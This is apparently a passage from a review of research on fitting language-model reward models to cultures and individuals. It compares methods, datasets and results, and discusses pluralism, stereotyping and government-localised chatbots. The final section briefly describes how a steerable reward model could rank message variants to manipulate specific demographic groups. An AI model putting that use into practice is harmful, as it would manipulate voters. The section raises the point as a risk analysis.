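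Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries, using the OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA surveys. With 15 or 20 examples per group, it matched the groups' answers 7.1% better than the next-best method on the American survey and 8.4% better on the international one. They also trained a separate reward model for each group on the same examples. These reward models did worse than language models fine-tuned on the group's answers, probably because they overfitted. Reward models trained for individual countries on very little data may have the same problem.

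All of these results are for multiple-choice questions in English. Predicting how Nigerians answer a survey is a different task from predicting which of two long replies a Nigerian user would prefer. When Oh and colleagues ran GPO on their four countries, it improved the match only from 83.0 to 83.3. That is a much weaker result than in GPO's own study, but Oh and colleagues were comparing GPO with their own method, on countries they had chosen because their method succeeded there.

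Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, are more concerned with the group that a shared model serves worst. They train a single policy model with each user's group named in the prompt, and aim to minimise the largest loss of any group:

minimise over policies: max over groups g of loss(policy, data from g)

Each group has a weight that grows when its loss is high. The algorithm multiplies each weight by e raised to the power of its group's loss times a step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, if two groups start with equal weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.9 and 0.4, a step size of 1 gives new weights of 0.62 and 0.38, so the first group counts more in the next update. Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, the method needs no separate reward models, because it works directly with DPO or a similar loss.

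Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with GlobalOpinionQA answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary training, it improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences among the five. They acknowledge that the method offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn, and that focusing on the worst-off group can lower average performance.

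Their training pairs also leave out disagreement within each country. The chosen answer is always the most popular one, and the rejected answer is picked at random from the rest. If 45% of Egyptians give one answer and 40% another, the model learns only to prefer the first.

### Learning from a person's own choices

The next two methods dispense with countries altogether and adapt to each user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, have a network called an encoder read a few labelled pairs from one person and summarise that person's tastes as a vector z. The reward model then receives z as an additional input:

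P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

The method, VPL, trains the encoder and the reward model together. The encoder outputs a range of plausible vectors instead of one, and a penalty reduces how much unnecessary information it stores about a person. VPL requires no demographic information, but the dataset must record which choices came from the same annotator.

Because only differences between rewards affect the loss, one user's rewards can end up on a much larger scale than another's. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace a response's reward with the average chance that the user prefers it to another response, which always lies between 0 and 1. This is the same quantity as in a Borda count, but for one person instead of a mixed population.

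VPL predicted the preferences of simulated users much better than an ordinary reward model did, though none of the differences between these users was cultural. In one dataset, two users ranked four kinds of pet differently. VPL predicted every choice correctly, while the ordinary model got 63% right on the pairs where the users disagreed. In another, one user always preferred the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. VPL scored about 75% there, compared with 50% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model's low score is unsurprising because the team had removed the pairs on which the two users agreed.

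Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, describe each user as a mixture of a few typical users, or prototypes. Each prototype p is a point in a space that the model learns, and a user's own ideal point a is a weighted average:

a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The user tends to prefer whichever response lies closer to a. For a new user, the prototypes stay fixed and the model learns only the weights, which takes far less data than training a new reward model. In principle, this would suit cultural differences quite well, because two countries could contain the same few types of people in different proportions, and an individual Chilean would not have to resemble the average Chilean.

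PAL worked well when its developers built clear groups into the data. In a test with images, they added colour filters to create two sets of users with different tastes. PAL predicted 95% of the choices correctly, compared with 75% for a reward model with a single set of preferences. With real ratings of Reddit summaries, adding prototypes barely helped, as accuracy was 59.3% with one and 59.7% with five. Chen and colleagues suspect that the annotators' strict instructions had removed most of the disagreement from the data.

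Their simulations also show that learning several sets of preferences can be worse than learning one when each person makes too few choices. In the simulation based on personality types, each person gave between 75 and 1,000 answers.

| Method | What adapts to the group or person | Data needed | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCPO | A separate reward model for each country | The country's preference pairs and a global reward model | PRISM participants in seven countries, and surveys from four of them |
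| GPO | A module that reads examples | Answers from many groups for training, then 15 to 20 examples from a new one | Survey answers from 22 American groups and 14 countries |
| Group-robust training | One policy model that reads the group's name | Labelled pairs from every group | Survey answers from five countries |
| VPL | A vector inferred from a person's choices | Choices linked to annotators, then a few from each new user | Simulated users |
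| PAL | A person's mixture of prototypes | Many choices linked to annotators, then some from each new user | Simulated users, image choices and Reddit summaries |

### The same methods with real people

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) compared GPO, VPL and PAL on real choices by PRISM participants. VPL got about 58% right, GPO between 55% and 56%, and PAL between 54% and 57%, depending on the underlying language model. An LLM judge given no information about the participants scored between 52% and 54%.

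These figures aren't comparable with SCPO's, because the benchmark keeps difficult pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed and drops pairs whose ratings were less than 10 points apart. SCPO's data apparently include pairs with much closer ratings, such as two answers about cheating in exams that a Chilean participant rated 94 and 93. VPL's accuracy fell from 100% on simulated pet owners to 58% on real people, whose tastes are more complicated and who had supplied a median of 22 pairs each.

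Giving an LLM judge a participant's demographic details helped only a little. It raised accuracy by 3.3 points for the smallest of three Llama models and 1.3 points for the middle one, but lowered it by half a point for the largest. Ryan and colleagues had more success with their own method, which uses a language model to generate possible reasons for a person's earlier choices and keeps the reasons that help predict other choices. With the largest model, showing the judge a well-chosen set of the person's past choices raised accuracy from 54.4% to 57.8%.

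Work published in 2026 has mostly continued in this direction. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) adapts GPO, VPL and PAL to newer language models and points out a practical problem with PAL. PAL stores a separate set of weights for each user seen in training, so a new user has to supply some choices and the developer has to fit new weights before PAL can personalise for that user.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) presents a reward model that adjusts its judgments to example preference pairs supplied at test time, without retraining. In one test, the researchers reverse a fraction of the examples and check whether the model follows the reversed preference on the same fraction of new pairs. If 30% of the examples are reversed, it should do so about 30% of the time. A reward model that passed this test with examples from a divided country could represent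 the division instead of only the majority's preference. So far, the tests have used moral dilemmas and safety data, not choices from different countries.

### Making up for the shortage of data

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) returned to whole countries and generated the missing preference pairs. They started from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 92 countries. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the population by sex, age and education. Language models then turned each person's answers into realistic requests for advice, each with one response that fits the person's values and one that doesn't. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs, roughly 25,000 per country.

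The pairs preserve much of the difference between countries. A simple classifier could identify which of five countries a respondent came from 78% of the time using the generated pairs, compared with 89% using the original survey answers and 20% by guessing. But 25,000 pairs generated from 100 questionnaires contain less information than 25,000 separate human choices. The language models also had to fill in much that the respondents never said, such as what a person who values obedience in children would want to hear about a particular family argument.

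The team used DPO to train separate assistants for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They compared the assistants' answers to everyday dilemmas with the results of GLOBE, a study of cultural differences based on a different survey. Training on PLURAL reduced the average error by up to 27.7%. In a blind comparison, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the assistants' answers more typical of their country's values than the comparison models' answers.

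This is better evidence than SCPO has that country-specific training can change what people see, because the evaluators lived in the countries concerned and read an assistant's answers. But they were asked about the values "commonly held" in the country, not which answer they would want themselves. The team also chose the 36 prompts on which the two assistants differed most, so the difference would be harder to notice in everyday use.

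Agarwal and colleagues trained assistants directly and did not build a reward model, although their data would allow it. A future study could train SCPO's two reward models on PLURAL and test them on the choices of real people in the same countries. This would show whether more data can improve a strong model such as Tülu 3, or whether a country's preferences are too varied for a single reward model to learn.

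## Rewards built from written norms, survey answers and stated criteria

A few dozen people's votes reveal little about a country, because most of those votes depend on which response is clearer or more accurate. Several teams have therefore started from a written account of a culture, such as a list of customs or survey results, and rewarded responses that agree with it. This needs far fewer annotators, and anyone can read the account and object to it. But any flaws in the account carry over to the reward, and someone has to choose the account's source.

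### A judge that writes criteria before its verdict

Zhang and colleagues, who built the CARB benchmark, also developed Think-as-Locals, a method that trains a generative reward model to write down criteria before it compares two responses. The model first classifies the task as reasoning (such as mathematics) or chat, which includes questions about culture. For a chat task, it lists weighted criteria, explains why it chose them, assesses both responses, and names a winner.

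The team trained the judge by reinforcement learning. For each preference pair, the judge writes eight evaluations, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has two parts:

verdict reward = +1 if the verdict matches the label, −1 if it does not

criteria reward = P(correct verdict after the written reasoning) − P(correct verdict without it)

Suppose the judge would pick the labelled response 50% of the time without writing anything, and 80% of the time after writing its criteria and assessment. The criteria reward is 0.3. If another attempt lowers the probability to 40%, the reward is −0.1, even if the judge names the right winner. The reward therefore distinguishes reasoning that helped from a lucky guess. Removing the verdict reward reduced accuracy the most. Without the criteria reward, the evaluations became more random and varied more erratically in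 length.

Neither reward checks whether the criteria are true of the culture. In one published example, a question in Chinese asks which observation about etiquette is accurate. Response A states that Chinese guests usually arrive on time, and response B that they often come a little late so as not to seem too eager. The original judge chose B, while the trained judge chose A, which matches the label. The trained judge's criteria were accuracy (60%), relevance (30%) and completeness (10%), which could apply to a question about any country. Its choice depended on the claim that Chinese hosts expect punctuality, which appears only when it applies the accuracy criterion. Readers can see that claim and dispute it, which they could not do if the judge gave only a score.

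### How much of the gain comes from the data

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB and of the general benchmark M-RewardBench:

| Model trained as a judge | CARB before | CARB after | M-RewardBench before | M-RewardBench after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.6% | 78.8% | 77.1% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 63.6% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
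| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71.4% | 84.3% | 86.0% | 89.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.0% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 49.9% | 66.8% | 74.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.1% | 46.6% | 58.5% | 65.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge overtook Qwen3-235B, which had led the full CARB ranking and scored 76.0% in these three languages. The other model families gained much less. Gemma, Llama and Mistral improved about as much on M-RewardBench as on CARB, so they may have become better judges in general without learning much about culture.

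The training data also closely resembled the test. Of roughly 34,700 training examples, 15,459 came from material that the team had set aside while building CARB. These were not the test questions, but their responses were generated from reference passages in the same way. A judge can learn to recognise responses generated this way without learning what people in Japan or Iraq would prefer.

RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge that also reasons before giving its verdict, scored 54.6% on CARB with its original training. When Zhang and colleagues retrained it on their own data, it scored 75.5%, 3.3 points below Think-as-Locals at the same size. Most of Think-as-Locals' advantage over existing judges of that size therefore comes from the data, and the new rewards add a few points.

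Scores above 80% are also hard to interpret, because a judge that scores 84% on CARB is probably getting some of its points for agreeing with doubtful labels. About a third of the training examples came from CARE, a dataset in which native annotators rated responses to culture-specific questions from 1 to 10. It would have been better to hold back some of those ratings and use them to test whether the judge agrees with local people.

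The evidence that written criteria reduce reliance on surface cues is more convincing. The team repeated its earlier test with altered responses, running the trained judge with and without its criteria. With the criteria, reversing the cultural content changed the score most, and surface changes such as rephrasing affected it much less than without them. Because the judge was the same in both cases, the criteria themselves seem to help. As before, however, the team measured this indirectly rather than from the judge's verdicts.

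### Norms that nobody mentions

CARB often asks about customs directly, whereas people who want advice usually describe a situation and may not realise that a custom applies. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for such cases. They collected about 1,630 norms from three existing datasets and had language models turn each into up to three situations. In one, colleagues in a German office give someone a farewell gift, and the person has to decide whether to open it straight away. The description doesn't mention the relevant norm, which is that people open a gift when they receive it.

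To check each situation, one model tried to infer the norm from the details. A second model, which was given the norm, judged whether the details offered enough clues without making the norm too obvious. Models revised the situations that failed for up to five rounds, and the team discarded any that still failed. The final dataset contains 4,192 situations from 19 cultures.

Ten language models then responded to every situation, and the team generated further responses that deliberately varied in quality. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was given the norm and graded each response from 1 (clearly wrong or the opposite of what is appropriate) to 5 (fully appropriate). Any two responses to the same situation with different grades could form a preference pair. Yuan and colleagues used these pairs to train two classifier reward models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, using the standard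 Bradley-Terry loss. The trained models take the name of the culture, the situation and the response as input, but not the norm.

To test them, the team had six language models write 16 responses to each situation and let different reward models pick the best:

| Reward model | Parameters | NormCompass, 1 to 5 | CultureForest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | – | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| CRISP | 0.6 billion | 3.87 | 58.9 |
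| CRISP | 4 billion | 3.92 | 60.2 |
| Skywork V2 | 4 billion | 3.71 | 55.4 |
| QRM | 27 billion | 3.80 | 56.2 |
| INF-ORM | 70 billion | 3.83 | 55.4 |

NormCompass is the team's own test of 222 situations. GPT-5.6 Sol grades it, and CRISP learned to predict that model's grades, so CRISP's lead there is unsurprising. CultureForest is a fairer test because a different model grades it, checking each answer against three norms, although two of CRISP's authors helped create it. On CultureForest, all seven general reward models that the team tried picked worse responses than random choice did. CRISP beat random choice by only about three points, but did so with a model far smaller than most of its rivals.

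A further experiment suggests why general reward models struggle. For each of 100 situations, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an appropriate response, a vague one, and one that recommended the opposite action in an equally polite tone. The team kept the 71 sets in which the same model's grades confirmed the intended order. General reward models usually preferred the appropriate response to the vague one, but preferred it to the polite opposite considerably less reliably. In the German example, they favoured thanking everyone warmly and opening the gift later in private.

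Yuan and colleagues also used the 4-billion-parameter model to train three assistants. On CultureForest, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 56.2 to 57.6 and Qwen3-8B's stayed at 60.1. A distilled DeepSeek model's score rose from 39.9 to 51.8, partly because it produced fewer answers in an invalid format. Training Qwen3-4B with the general Skywork model instead cut its CultureForest score to 24.0. A lack of cultural knowledge alone can't easily explain this drop, because the same training raised the assistant's NormCompass score from 3.27 to 3.52.

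The team then added a second reward from a model that has access to the norm and estimates the probability that the assistant's answer and explanation are based on it. This raised Qwen3-4B's CultureForest score to 60.3. Training with CRISP alone had made answers worse in situations where the assistant already understood the norm, and the second reward reduced this effect.

### Turning a survey into rules

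The norms in CRISP come from datasets about customs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) took the norms in *CultureRL* from the World Values Survey. They selected 62 questions whose most common answer differs between countries and sorted them into eight topics, such as religion, gender roles and work. They then turned each country's most common answer to each question into a written statement. For Iraq, one statement expresses strong agreement that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.

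During training, software matches each user question to the nearest topic and retrieves the target country's statements on it. GPT-4o-mini then compares the assistant's response with them:

- +1 if the response supports at least one statement and contradicts none
- −1 if it contradicts any statement
- 0 if it is unrelated or evasive

The team used these rewards to train small Qwen assistants for nine countries, with 500 questions per country and no example answers. When each country had its own assistant, the average match with the survey rose from 72.5 to 79.5, compared with 75.9 for ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. Some of this gain is unsurprising because the norms came from the same survey. But the assistants also moved closer to all nine countries on a separate questionnaire based on psychologist Geert Hofstede's work, which is better evidence that what they learned generalizes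 beyond the survey.

Part of the improvement probably comes from getting better at answering survey questions, so it is less clear how much is specific to each country. A single assistant trained on all nine countries together averaged 82.8 on the World Values Survey, and it matched the United States better (84.7) than the assistant trained only on American norms did (76.7).

Converting survey answers into rules also discards the size of the majority. A response that supports the majority's view earns 2 points more than one that contradicts it, whether 51% or 99% of the country agrees. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to people's individual choices would learn a gap of 0.04 for the 51% majority and 4.6 for the 99% majority. A response that fairly presented both sides of an even split could earn −1, because a single contradiction outweighs any amount of support.

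In one published example, a question from PRISM asks whether someone who has completely cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The assistant trained for Iraq answers yes and cites the importance of family in Iraqi culture. The version trained on example answers acknowledges that the user may feel conflicted and lists things to consider. Zhao and colleagues consider the shorter, more decisive answer better aligned with Iraq. But people who ask this question are more likely than most Iraqis to disagree with the norm.

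Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, tested whether norms improve when the model that writes them is also given the less popular answers. They put the norms into the prompt instead of using them as a reward. For their largest model, norms based only on the top answer raised the alignment score from 65.6 to 68.2, while norms based on all the answers in order of popularity raised it only to 65.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra answers add noise. However, their score measures the distance from each country's majority answer, so it gives no credit for representing minority views. One of their norms reads "Americans hold and express core religious beliefs", which leaves out Americans who have none.

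### Why rewarding common answers produces a single answer

A developer could use the survey percentages directly instead of writing rules. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ACE-Align* as a baseline for their own method. A language model answers a survey question as a person from a given country and social group would, and its reward is the share of real respondents who chose the same answer.

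This looks faithful to the population, since an answer chosen by 60% of people earns 0.6 and one chosen by 40% earns 0.4. But training maximises the average reward. If p(a) is the share of people who choose answer a and q(a) is how often the model gives it, then

average reward = sum over all answers of p(a) · q(a)

For a population that splits 60 to 40, this gives:

| Model's answers | Average reward | Match with the population |
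| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 / 50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The model gets the most reward by always giving the majority answer, which scores 0.6 rather than 0.4, even though always giving it is the worst match in the table. A penalty for moving away from the original model can stop training before it reaches that point, but the reward still increases as the model gives the majority answer more often.

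Luo and colleagues also tried a reward that takes account of how often the model already gives each answer:

reward = log(share of people who chose the answer / share of the model's recent answers that were the same)

If the model gives the majority answer 80% of the time for the same population, that answer gets a reward of log(0.6 / 0.8) = −0.29 and the minority answer gets log(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.69. Training therefore shifts the model back toward the minority answer. Both rewards reach zero when the model's answers split 60 to 40.

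The team compared several methods in 14 countries, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. These are the results when the prompt specified a country and one personal trait:

| Training signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| Share of respondents as the reward | 80.4 | 76.2 |
| Preference pairs that favour the more common answer | 81.6 | 77.8 |
| Each group's most common answer as the correct one | 80.3 | 79.5 |
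| Reward that compares the two shares | 83.9 | 77.9 |
| ACE-Align | 85.9 | 83.5 |

Using the share of respondents as the reward made both models worse than no training, as expected from the calculation. The reward that compares shares helped Llama but not Qwen, so a reward with the right optimum does not guarantee a good result. The methods also use different training algorithms, which may explain some of the differences.

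ACE-Align adds a training goal for differences within a country. The model must reproduce how survey answers shift when one trait changes, such as rural or urban residence, while the others stay the same. The traits that matter vary by country. On migration, the largest difference comes from education in Australia and from rural or urban residence in India. However, the method uses only gender, education, residence and marital status, and omits religion, ethnicity and language. It also skips any comparison in which either group has fewer than ten respondents, which excludes many small minorities.

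All of these survey-based rewards need a fixed list of answers. To apply them to ordinary advice, a developer would first have to use a model to sort free-text responses by the survey answer they express, and that model would add its own errors and biases.

### Whose account of the culture counts

The methods differ most in what they treat as the authority on a culture:

| Method | Authority | What a minority view earns | Human check |
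| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think-as-Locals | Reference passages, and native raters in CARE | Usually a loss, unless a rater shares the view | Native raters for part of the training data; students for a sample of the test |
| CRISP | Norms from existing datasets, applied by GPT-5.6 Sol | A low grade if it goes against the norm | Two annotators for 100 responses |
| CultureRL | The most common survey answer, applied by GPT-4o-mini | −1 | The researchers' own labels for 101 responses, all on Chinese norms |
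| Share of respondents as the reward | All the survey answers | A smaller reward, which training then drives out | None beyond the survey itself |

A reference passage does not show how many people follow a custom, so a reward model trained on it cannot distinguish a nearly universal rule from one that half the country ignores. Surveys record this split, but CultureRL discards it and the share-based reward loses it during training. Survey questions are also general, and Yao and colleagues found that the answers are a poor guide to concrete cases. An AI grader has to decide what the norm requires in each situation, and its own assumptions about good manners can influence that decision. Local raters are the most direct source, and their ratings can capture disagreement, but they are also the most expensive.

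The human checks mostly test whether responses were graded correctly against a written account of a culture, not whether that account is right. CRISP's two annotators saw the norm and graded how well each response handled the situation in light of it. They agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about as well as with each other (0.73 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two people cannot represent 19 cultures. In CultureRL, GPT-4o-mini matched the researchers' labels 81% of the time, but those labels recorded whether a response supported the Chinese statements, not whether Chinese people would want it. For free-form answers, GPT-4o compared the assistants using the same kind of survey statements that had served as the reward. None of these studies asked people in the target countries which assistant's answers they preferred, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had people in three countries judge how typical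 the answers were.

How much a minority loses also depends on the question. Someone who would rather open a farewell gift in private still benefits from knowing what German colleagues expect. But a user asking about paying for an estranged relative's care wants to know what to do, and the majority's view is a much weaker basis for that decision. Norm-based rewards are therefore better suited to etiquette than to personal decisions.

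Yuan and colleagues ask readers to treat their norms as "contextual references rather than universal prescriptions", but a single reward score cannot preserve that qualification in training. A reward built from a survey could preserve at least some of it. For example, CultureRL could keep a statement for every answer that more than a fifth of the country's respondents gave, and give −1 only to responses that fit none of those statements.

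## Should reward models be fitted to cultures?

Rewarding every answer that has substantial support would train an assistant to tolerate several views, while fitting the reward to a country's majority would train it to take a side. Researchers disagree about which is better, partly because "pluralistic alignment", the aim of serving people with differing values, can mean several things.

### Three kinds of pluralism

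*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The "Overton window" is the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable.) A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

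Suppose a user writes that her father can no longer live alone and asks what to do. In her country, 60% of people would have him move in with family, 30% would pay for a carer at home, and 10% would choose a care home.

| Kind of pluralism | What the user gets | What the reward model has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overton | One reply that sets out all three options | Reward replies for covering the reasonable options and penalise unreasonable ones |
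| Steerable | Advice based on a stated view, such as "family duty comes first" | Take the view as an input and score how well the reply follows from it |
| Distributional | One option, picked at random with chances of 60%, 30% and 10% | Compare how often the assistant gives each option with how often people do |

For the Overton version, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping their answers, and dropping those with too little support. A reply can then be scored on the share of reasonable options it includes and the share of its own options that are reasonable. A reply that covers two of the three reasonable options and adds an indefensible one would score two-thirds on both. The reward model doesn't need to know where the user lives, so a single score could serve everyone. But someone still has to set the minimum level of support, and that makes choosing the list a cultural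 decision. At 15%, the care home would drop off the list in this country and stay on it in many others. A badly chosen list can also give a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even a single small model can learn to answer this way.

Steering requires the conditioned reward described earlier, r(x, y, c), with the chosen view as c. It works most clearly when c is a principle. If c is a country, its people may still disagree about the right answer, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. The view can also be a single user's, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts this kind of personalisation as steerable pluralism.

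Distributional pluralism produces odd advice, since one user in ten would hear only about care homes, whatever her circumstances. It is better suited to simulating surveys. Sorensen and colleagues found that turning a raw language model into an assistant usually makes it less distributionally pluralistic. After this training, the distance between Gemma 7B's answers to international survey questions and those of Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance from American respondents rose almost as much, from 0.36 to 0.52, which suggests that the model mainly became more decisive rather than moving closer to American views.

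### The argument for steering, premise by premise

Oh and colleagues, who developed SCPO, say that language models should serve cultural communities "in a manner that is acceptable to each community". The argument for giving each culture its own reward model, or its own setting of a shared one, rests on four premises:

1. Reasonable people in different cultures want different answers.
2. A single reward score favours some of those people over others.
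3. People affected by an assistant have a claim to see their values represented in it.
4. Developers can steer a reward model toward a culture's values.

People want different answers, but on many subjects the differences have little to do with their country. For everyday requests, the distributions of values looked similar across the five countries in the YouGov survey. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank responses to prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. A language model ranked the same responses by OpenAI's published rules for its assistants, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. About a third of the participants lived in the United States and all of them could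 read English, so agreement worldwide is probably lower. Still, the case for steering is much stronger on some subjects than on others.

The theory and the audits give good support to the claim that a single score favours some people over others, but that claim alone doesn't show that reward models should be steered toward a culture. A single score can also favour an answer that most people accept, like the open reply to the grieving user. Such an answer is harder to find when a reply can't accommodate every preference. A message declining an invitation can't be both blunt and indirect, and a user who wants a recommendation won't be satisfied with a list of options.

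The claim that people are entitled to representation is a moral premise, and contractualism offers one defence of it. Contractualism holds that rules are justified if the people who live under them could agree to them. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) recommends this approach because it avoids domination, in which one party imposes its view on the rest. But people can have a say in an assistant's rules without the assistant repeating their own opinions to them as advice. A reward model trained on users' preferences also represents only the person asking, even though the answer affects the father in the example too.

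The evidence suggests that steering a reward model by a clearly stated value is more feasible than steering it by nationality. In EVALUESTEER, judges did well when given only the relevant values but much worse when given a full profile. In SCPO, training on a country's own choices barely improved the stronger of the two reward models.

The four premises also give no reason to fit reward models to cultures rather than to individuals. Yao and colleagues argue that data on individuals are expensive to collect, and that one person's preferences can't determine how to behave in situations governed by shared expectations. The argument is convincing when someone asks what to wear to a funeral, but less so for the woman deciding about her father, because she may already know what her relatives expect.

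### Countries are not single cultures

A reward model fitted to a country may treat each user as a typical citizen. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 55 questions from the World Values Survey. The models answered for 1,000 real respondents, first with no information about them and then with a profile listing traits such as age, education, occupation and continent. Five of the seven models matched the respondents' own answers better with the profile. For GPT-5.1, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.61.

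This came with a loss of individuality. In 81% of cases, GPT-5.1's answers were closer than the person's own answers to the typical answers of their demographic group. The figure was 83% for the largest Qwen model, compared with about 50% for another member of the same group.

These percentages sound worse than they are, because a model that knows only a few traits should guess something close to the group's typical answer, and one that always gave exactly that answer would score 100%. The harm comes when a model sticks to its guess after learning more about the person. Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments. GPT-5.1's answers became less typical of the group, with its figure falling to 32%, but their correlation with the person's own answers also fell, to between 0.54 and 0.57, which is lower than with no information.

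*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) compared language models with people in ten countries, some with one main culture and some with several. On some subjects the models converged on a consensus that people did not share, and on others they matched the human consensus but were too certain of it. A reward model with the same tendencies would score responses as if a disputed custom were settled.

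The best reply is to use the country only as a starting point. Suppose 70% of people in a user's country favour care by the family, and the user mentions that she has already turned down a job to look after her father and is exhausted. If people who prefer outside help are four times as likely to write this as people who prefer family care, the odds change from 70:30 to 70:120. The chance that she favours family care falls to 37%, so what she wrote outweighs her nationality. A reward model that worked this way would not stereotype her, but it would have to give her own words enough weight, and EVALUESTEER suggests that many judges fail to do so.

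### Majorities can be wrong about minorities

A reward model that accurately reflects a country's preferences will also reflect its prejudices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that if most annotators don't notice a form of discrimination, a model trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. Asking the people who are harmed doesn't always solve this, because people adapt their preferences to what is available to them, an observation the paper takes from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. A daughter who has always expected to give up work for her parents may sincerely say she prefers to.

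Defenders of steering usually answer that the same basic limits should apply whatever the target culture. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules mentioned above, includes "red-line principles" on human safety and human rights. They apply to every deployment and rule out helping with persecution, mass surveillance and terrorism, among other things.

Such a floor deals with the worst cases, but most cultural conflict is over behavior it allows. None of the red lines would stop an assistant from telling the daughter to leave her job. A floor high enough to prevent this would impose one view of gender equality everywhere. Many people would welcome that, but they would be rejecting the idea that each culture's preferences should decide, at least on this subject.

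Developers can also change whose judgements count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators from the people most directly affected or, when disagreement is severe, giving all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. For advice about ageing parents, that could mean asking people who have cared for a parent and old people who depend on care, instead of a cross-section of adults. This protects some minorities better than a national average would, but someone still has to decide who is most affected.

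### Who speaks for a culture

Even a well-meaning developer has to choose among the things people ask for. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked the participants in OpenAI's 19-country study to write and rate criteria for good responses. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some criteria called for no moral or religious commentary, while others called for Islamic context or a discussion of patriarchal power.

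The team published all the usable criteria and a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For this prompt, the shorter version includes criteria for a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality, but none for the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants, most of whom probably had no connection with Senegal. A reward model trained on it would learn nothing about the participants' disagreement.

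A government may also claim to speak for a culture. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with the technology group G42 on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would be adapted to the local dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. OpenAI told Albergotti that the version was for government use and that the global ChatGPT would remain available in the country. A single anonymous source, who had worked on the project, said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were still under discussion when the article appeared in February.

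On the same day, OpenAI set out its general policy in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). It gave a much less controversial example, a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, adapted to the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI states that localisation may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the response must state what type of information is missing and why.

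These safeguards are useful but have two gaps. First, the red lines cover every deployment, but OpenAI makes the promises about facts and disclosure for products it offers directly to consumers, which might not include a version built for a government. Second, the disclosure rule deals with information that someone has removed or added, but a reward model can change an assistant without doing either. If it scores deferential advice slightly higher than critical advice, the assistant will become more deferential, even though each response will look complete.

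Neither the Emirati nor the Estonian case is known to involve a culture-specific reward model. Albergotti reports only that OpenAI adapts its existing models through further training instead of building new ones. The cases show that governments want local versions and at least one company is willing to provide them. Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, because people can run open models on their own devices. That may help a determined dissident, but most people will use whatever their school or employer provides.

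### Tailored persuasion

A scorer that can predict which reply a group will like could also help someone manipulate that group. A political campaign could generate 16 versions of a message, use the scorer to predict which one older religious voters would like most, and send them that version. It could repeat this for every other group without training anything.

It is unclear how much a steerable reward model would add to existing tools for persuasion. Any capable chat model can already rewrite a message for a particular audience, and the message people like best is not always the one that changes their minds. None of the steering studies measured persuasion. OpenAI's red lines prohibit the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, but such rules don't bind someone who downloads an open reward model.

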